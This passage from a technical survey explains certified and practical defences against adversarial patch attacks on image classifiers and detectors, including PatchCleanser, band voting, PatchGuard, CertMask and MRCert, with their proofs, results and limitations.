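On clothes, adding Jedi or NAPGuard to the training barely improved the results. Adding ASD raised the score by 41 points on the tiled pattern and 15 on camouflage, but ASD without the training reached only 15.9 and 4.7, so neither is enough on its own. The advantage of combining them also varies between detectors. On YOLOv8, the combination scored 53.1 against camouflage, compared with 51.4 for the training alone and 60.4 for the training with LGS.

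Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks against ASD, more than many researchers try against their own defences. Other researchers may still find a stronger attack, for example one that uses large areas of flat colour.

The method also scored an AP of 100 for both patterns on 384 frames from videos of people in real adversarial clothes. But the clothes' designers had computed the patterns against an undefended detector, and the trained detector scored 99 and 100 on the same frames without ASD. Nobody has yet filmed someone wearing clothes made to beat the combined defence.

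## Defences with a proof of robustness

Testing a practical defence shows only that it resists the attacks tried so far. LGS seemed to work until Chiang and colleagues included it in the attacker's search. Designers of certified defences try to prove that no patch of a stated size and shape can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern and however much the attacker knows.

### What the proof covers

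Let $D$ be the whole defended system, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of region masks that the attacker may choose from, such as every 32 × 32 square. The system is certified on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$D\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta\big) = y \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every } \delta$$

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures for which the designers can prove that the model's answer is correct and that no patch within the assumed limits can change it. Accuracy on the test set therefore can't fall below this figure under any such attack. A picture without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof can fail even when no successful patch exists.

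Nobody could prove robustness by trying every patch. A 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 × 224 picture, and its 3,072 colour values allow about $10^{7398}$ patterns at each one. But if the defender covers the whole patch with a blank area, the picture is the same whatever pattern is underneath, so the defender only has to account for the positions.

A few larger blank areas can deal with all of them. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ defence masks along each side, PatchCleanser uses

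$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1$$

where $s$ is the step from one defence mask to the next and $m$ is the width of each. With $n=224$, $p=32$ and $k=6$, the step is 33 and the width is 64. The left edges fall in columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and the top edges in the same rows. A patch that starts anywhere in columns 0 to 32 fits under the first defence mask in its row, one that starts in columns 33 to 65 fits under the second, and so on. Together, 36 defence masks therefore cover all 37,249 positions.

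### Provable training

The first certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation to calculate how far a patch could shift each value inside the network. It doesn't cover any part of the image. For a given patch position, every pixel under the patch gets the range 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. The program then carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time.

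Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$, where $a$ is a pixel under the patch that can take any value from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a pixel outside it with the value 0.4. The result lies between −0.4 and 1.6. If the next step replaces negative values with 0, the range becomes 0 to 1.6. Continuing this way through the network gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every class. If the lowest score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for every other class, no pattern at that position can change the label. The program repeats this for every patch position.

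The ranges are valid but often far too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons copy the same pixel, the difference between them is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow by using the worst-case scores in the training loss.

This training is slow. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions even in a 32 × 32 pixel image, and training their larger network on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. They instead trained it on a small selection of positions and checked every position afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the network reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%, whereas the same design normally reaches a clean accuracy of about 89%. They wrote that the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

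### Voting with narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, found a proof that takes much less computation. Their classifier receives one vertical band of the picture at a time, with the rest blanked out, and votes for a label. The label with the most votes across all bands becomes the prediction. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands, one starting in each column, and bands that run off the right edge continue at the left.

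A patch can only change the votes of bands that it touches. If the bands are $s$ pixels wide and the patch is $m$ pixels wide, a band touches the patch when it starts anywhere from $s-1$ columns before the patch's left edge to the patch's last column. That makes

$$m + s - 1$$

bands. With bands 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, the number is 50.

In the worst case, all 50 had voted for the correct label and the patch moves them to the same rival. The correct label loses 50 votes and the rival gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe. If "stop sign" has 150 votes and "speed limit" has 40, the attacker can at best change the counts to 100 and 90. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or what the patch looks like.

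Wider bands show more of the object, but a patch touches more of them. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of pictures against a 5 × 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. It took about 2.5 hours to train on one graphics chip, compared with 15.4 hours for Chiang and colleagues' best model. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNet, where Levine and Feizi reported a clean accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9% with 25-pixel bands and 42 × 42 patches. At those sizes, the required lead rises to more than 132 votes.

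The rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose that at some position the patch touches 50 bands, of which 30 had voted for the correct label and 20 for the rival. The attacker can then reduce the lead by at most 60, by switching the 30 correct votes to the rival. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how PatchGuard and some other defences use this more exact count for each patch position.

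They also extend it to systems that show users several likely labels, where the proof only has to show that the correct label stays on the list. In their example, "panda" has nine votes, "cat" four and "dog" four, and a patch controls three of panda's votes. Panda can fall to six while either cat or dog rises to seven, but the attacker would need four votes to bring both level with panda. Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately, as if the attacker could use the same three votes twice, and concluded that panda might drop to third place. Counting each vote only once proves that panda stays in the top two.

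Better classifiers also helped. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that vision transformers made band voting more accurate and faster. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three transformer-based voting defences with clean accuracies of 69% to 71% on ImageNet and certified accuracies of 38% to 41% against a 32 × 32 patch.

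### Small receptive fields

PatchGuard applies similar reasoning inside the network. A patch affects most of ResNet-50's late features because their receptive fields are large, so Xiang and colleagues used networks in which each feature depends on only a small piece of the picture, such as 17 × 17 pixels. If neighbouring pieces start 8 pixels apart, a 32 × 32 patch overlaps at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 pieces.

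Those 36 features could still dominate an average if their values were large enough. PatchGuard looks for a cluster of features with unusually strong evidence for one class and discards it before adding up the rest. This removes an attacker's huge values, and values modest enough to be kept can't outweigh the other features. The proof checks that the correct label wins in the worst case for every possible position of the cluster.

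Classifying an image from small pieces lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because a piece 17 pixels wide may show fur but not the outline of a dog. PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 54.6% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 26.0% when protecting against a patch covering 2% of the image. An undefended vision transformer reached 84.8% clean accuracy.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds

PatchCleanser avoids most of this loss because it works with any classifier, including those with large receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues designed it to cover parts of the picture instead of restricting the network. With the 36 defence masks described above, it works like this:

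1. **First round.** Lay each defence mask over the picture in turn and run the classifier. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. **Second round.** Otherwise, find the most common label. For each defence mask that gave a different label, leave it in place and add each of the 36 defence masks to it in turn. If all 36 results match the label from the first round, return that label.
3. **Fallback.** If no minority label passes, return the most common label from the first round.

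Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier output "cat". In the first round, 34 of the defence's masks leave enough of the patch visible that the output is still "cat". Mask $A$ covers the whole patch and gives "dog", while mask $B$ covers part of it and gives "fox". The second round accepts "dog" if the output stays "dog" whichever second mask is added to $A$. It rejects "fox" because adding $A$ to $B$ covers the whole patch and gives "dog".

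This always works if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly with any two defence masks in place, including the same one twice. The proof starts from the fact that some defence mask $A$ covers the whole patch. The attacked and clean pictures are identical once $A$ is applied to both, so the condition guarantees the correct label for the attacked picture with $A$ alone and with $A$ plus any other defence mask.

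- **The first round can't agree on a wrong label**, because $A$ gives the correct one.
- **The second round can't accept a wrong label.** If some defence mask $B$ gives a wrong label, the program will at some point add $A$ to it. The result is the correct label, so the 36 results don't all match the wrong one.
- **The fallback can't return a wrong label.** If the most common label is wrong, the correct label from $A$ is in the minority. It then passes the second round, because every result with $A$ in place is correct, and the program never reaches the fallback.

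To certify one picture, the designers have to run the classifier with each of the 36 defence masks and each of the $36 \times 35 / 2 = 630$ pairs of masks, which makes 666 runs. A picture in ordinary use often needs only the 36 single-mask runs.

The table compares certified defences on ImageNet against a square patch that covers 2% of the picture and can appear anywhere in it. Xiang and colleagues compiled the figures.

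| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Band voting | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert (small receptive fields, voting) | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

With the transformer, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was higher than any earlier defence's accuracy on unattacked pictures, and it gave up less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. However, it was slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics chip. Using fewer defence masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but each mask then had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Certified accuracy also fell as patches grew, from 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch to 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

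Defences can give stronger guarantees if they only have to detect an attack, not recover the correct label. An earlier method, Minority Reports, guarantees either the correct label or an alarm. When Xiang and colleagues tested it, they could certify up to 74.3% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that a newer method of this kind can certify almost all correctly classified pictures. But an attacker can trigger the alarm at will. That may be acceptable at a checkpoint where staff can take over, but it is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to make the decision instead.

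### CertMask's missing step

The second round takes most of the computation. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, omit it and use a single round in which at least $k$ defence masks cover each possible patch position. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

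That comparison isn't safe, because their theorems prove only that the defence masks cover the patch often enough, not that the rule for choosing a label works when an attacker influences the other results. With $k=6$, the value they used, the six defence masks that cover the patch give the correct label. If the attacker's pattern leaves one more result correct and gives all the others the same wrong label, the correct label appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, and the program returns the wrong one. PatchCleanser uses a second round to prevent this.

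The saving in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 classifier runs for a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel defence masks in their 2% test. PatchCleanser needs only 666 runs to certify a picture, and only 36 to classify one when the first-round predictions agree.

### Training for road signs

PatchCleanser's condition is hard to meet when a small detail decides the label. Speed limit signs are the usual example, since 30, 50 and 80 look alike when the digits are hidden. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the problem on German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. On a small convolutional network, a defence mask at the border led to an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks led to a rate of 50% to 59%. The network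 certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

To fix this, they trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the defence masks, choosing central ones more often. They left PatchCleanser itself unchanged, so the proof still holds.

| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
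| Small convolutional network | With defence masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With defence masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Some of this gain comes from a weak baseline. PatchCleanser's designers had already trained their classifiers on images with large random squares hidden, but Saxena and colleagues' baseline omits that step. The comparison shows that such training is essential for road signs, but not how much better these particular pairs are than random squares.

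It's also unclear which parts of a picture the trained networks use. If two defence masks hide both digits, a correct answer has to come from something else, which could be an edge of a digit that is still visible or a peculiarity of the dataset, such as the background in which certain signs tend to appear. The certificate would be valid for the test picture either way, but the certified accuracy might not hold on other roads.

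### Object detectors

A detector needs a different guarantee because it returns a list of boxes. The covering argument still applies to hiding attacks with little change. If one mask removes the patch and the detector can still find the person, the person's box will appear in at least one of the covered pictures, so the defender can keep every box that appears in any of them.

ObjectSeeker, one of the two provable defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, draws horizontal and vertical lines across the picture and blanks out everything on one side of each line. A line just beyond a patch's edge removes the whole patch, whatever its size, so the designer doesn't have to know the size in advance. But enough of the object has to remain on the other side of the line, so a patch in the middle of someone's chest is harder to certify against than one on a wall beside them.

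The defence pools the boxes from all these pictures with those from the original and removes duplicates. It guarantees that some box still marks the object, but not that the box outlines it accurately. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, because pooling can keep false boxes, as it can in ASD. It would not protect the cars that remembered a stop sign after seeing it for one second from the easier attack, which is to make them detect a false sign.

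### Several patches and unknown sizes

The usual proof assumes one square patch of a known maximum size, and it may not hold if an attack even slightly exceeds these limits. PatchCleanser's 36 defence masks cover every 32-pixel patch, but a 33-pixel patch that starts in column 32 sticks out by one pixel from both neighbouring defence masks. PatchCleanser may still give the right answer in that case, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

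Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. A defender who allows for 64 × 64 patches when the real one is 32 × 32 loses hardly any clean accuracy, but certified accuracy falls to 46.1%. On a real object, the patch's size in pixels also depends on its distance from the camera, so a sticker within the limit at 20 metres may exceed it at 5 metres.

With two patches, band voting can lose twice as many votes, so the proof requires a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224 instead of more than 100. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the method for assumptions such as a single patch, and gives the example of medical images, where artefacts may overlap or lie in several places.

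PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of defence masks instead of single ones. The classifier must then be correct with any four masks in place, and with 36 masks there are 66,711 combinations of up to four. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures against two patches, each covering 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, so the 17-point drop comes from the freedom to split them between two places.

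### Eyeglass frames and other thin shapes

A proof for a square also covers every shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues point out. This helps with a round sticker but not with a pair of glasses. The frames printed in 2016 covered about 6.5% of the picture. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a square of that area would be only 57 pixels on a side, but the frames stretch across most of the face and are too wide to fit inside it.

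Suppose the eyeglasses are 160 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall. A square that contains them would fill half the picture, but PatchCleanser can use rectangles instead. Its formula gives 36 defence masks of 170 × 79 pixels, each covering 27% of the picture. To certify a face, the system would have to name the person correctly with any two masks in place, and two masks can hide more than half the picture, including both eyes.

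Whether band voting can guarantee a prediction against the frames depends on the direction of the bands. With vertical bands 19 pixels wide, the frames touch 178 of the 224 bands, so the required lead would be 356 votes, more than there are. With horizontal bands, the frames touch only 68, and a lead of more than 136 votes is enough. A tall, thin accessory would reverse the result, so a defender who doesn't know the accessory's shape can't tell which direction is better.

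Glasses could be easier to defend against than these figures suggest, because face-recognition software aligns each face, which puts the frames in roughly the same place in every image. A defender concerned only with glasses could therefore skip most mask positions and use a few masks only slightly larger than the frames. The system would then have to recognise people with the area around their eyes covered, and the attacker could switch to a hat or a sticker on the cheek. None of the certified accuracies above was measured on faces with frames.

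In the closest test to an eyeglass attack, Xiang and colleagues defended against many shapes at once. They found six rectangles such that any rectangular patch covering at most 1% of the picture, from a line one pixel high to a 22 × 22 square, fits inside at least one of them. With masks for all six, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures, compared with 68.2% for squares alone. Protection against thin shapes is therefore possible, but these patches had less than a sixth of the area of the glasses.

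### Certificates for pictures in use

A certified accuracy of 62.1% applies to a test collection. Checking PatchCleanser's condition requires a picture known to be clean and its correct label, which the program doesn't have when it classifies a new picture from a camera. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee the answer for an individual picture in that setting. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certification to classifiers that give a picture several labels, also uses its certification procedure only for evaluation.

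Without the label, a user could check whether all 666 results match the classifier's answer for the uncovered picture. Zhou and colleagues, who developed MRCert, prove that this check can't certify a picture if a patch has changed the classifier's answer and the clean picture would have passed the test. Suppose the patch changed the answer from "stop" to "speed limit". The defence mask that covers the patch restores "stop", which doesn't match "speed limit", so the picture isn't certified. PatchCleanser still returns "stop", but the user can't tell that this answer is guaranteed.

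MRCert can certify such pictures because an attacked picture and its clean original differ by only one patch. If MRCert can prove that no single patch, anywhere on the incoming picture, would change its answer, then its answer for the clean original must be the same.

The program can certify an answer in two ways. The first works for clean pictures, and certifies the classifier's label for the uncovered picture if it stays the same with any three defence masks in place. If that check fails, the program looks for one defence mask $A$ that gives the picture a label that doesn't change when it adds any three more. This suits attacked pictures, because $A$ removes the real patch and the other three masks allow for a second, hypothetical patch that the proof must also consider.

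The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on ImageNet. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and the voting defence uses a transformer. The last column counts pictures for which the program would certify both the clean picture and every patched version.

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified with all patched versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
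| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

MRCert keeps PatchCURE's high clean accuracy, but its stronger guarantee applies to far fewer pictures, especially with the larger patch. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures with computed patches. When the patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave the correct label with a certificate 35.1% of the time for 16 × 16 patches and 24.8% for 32 × 32, while PatchCURE never did.

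A certificate from MRCert assumes that the picture contains at most one patch of the stated size, and it guarantees only that the answer matches the one for the clean picture, which may itself be wrong. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem against the voting defence, whose lower clean accuracy gives it more wrong answers to certify, but it applies to MRCert too. Their main results count only correct answers with certificates, so they don't show how often a wrong answer gets one. The checks are also slow. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics chip, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.
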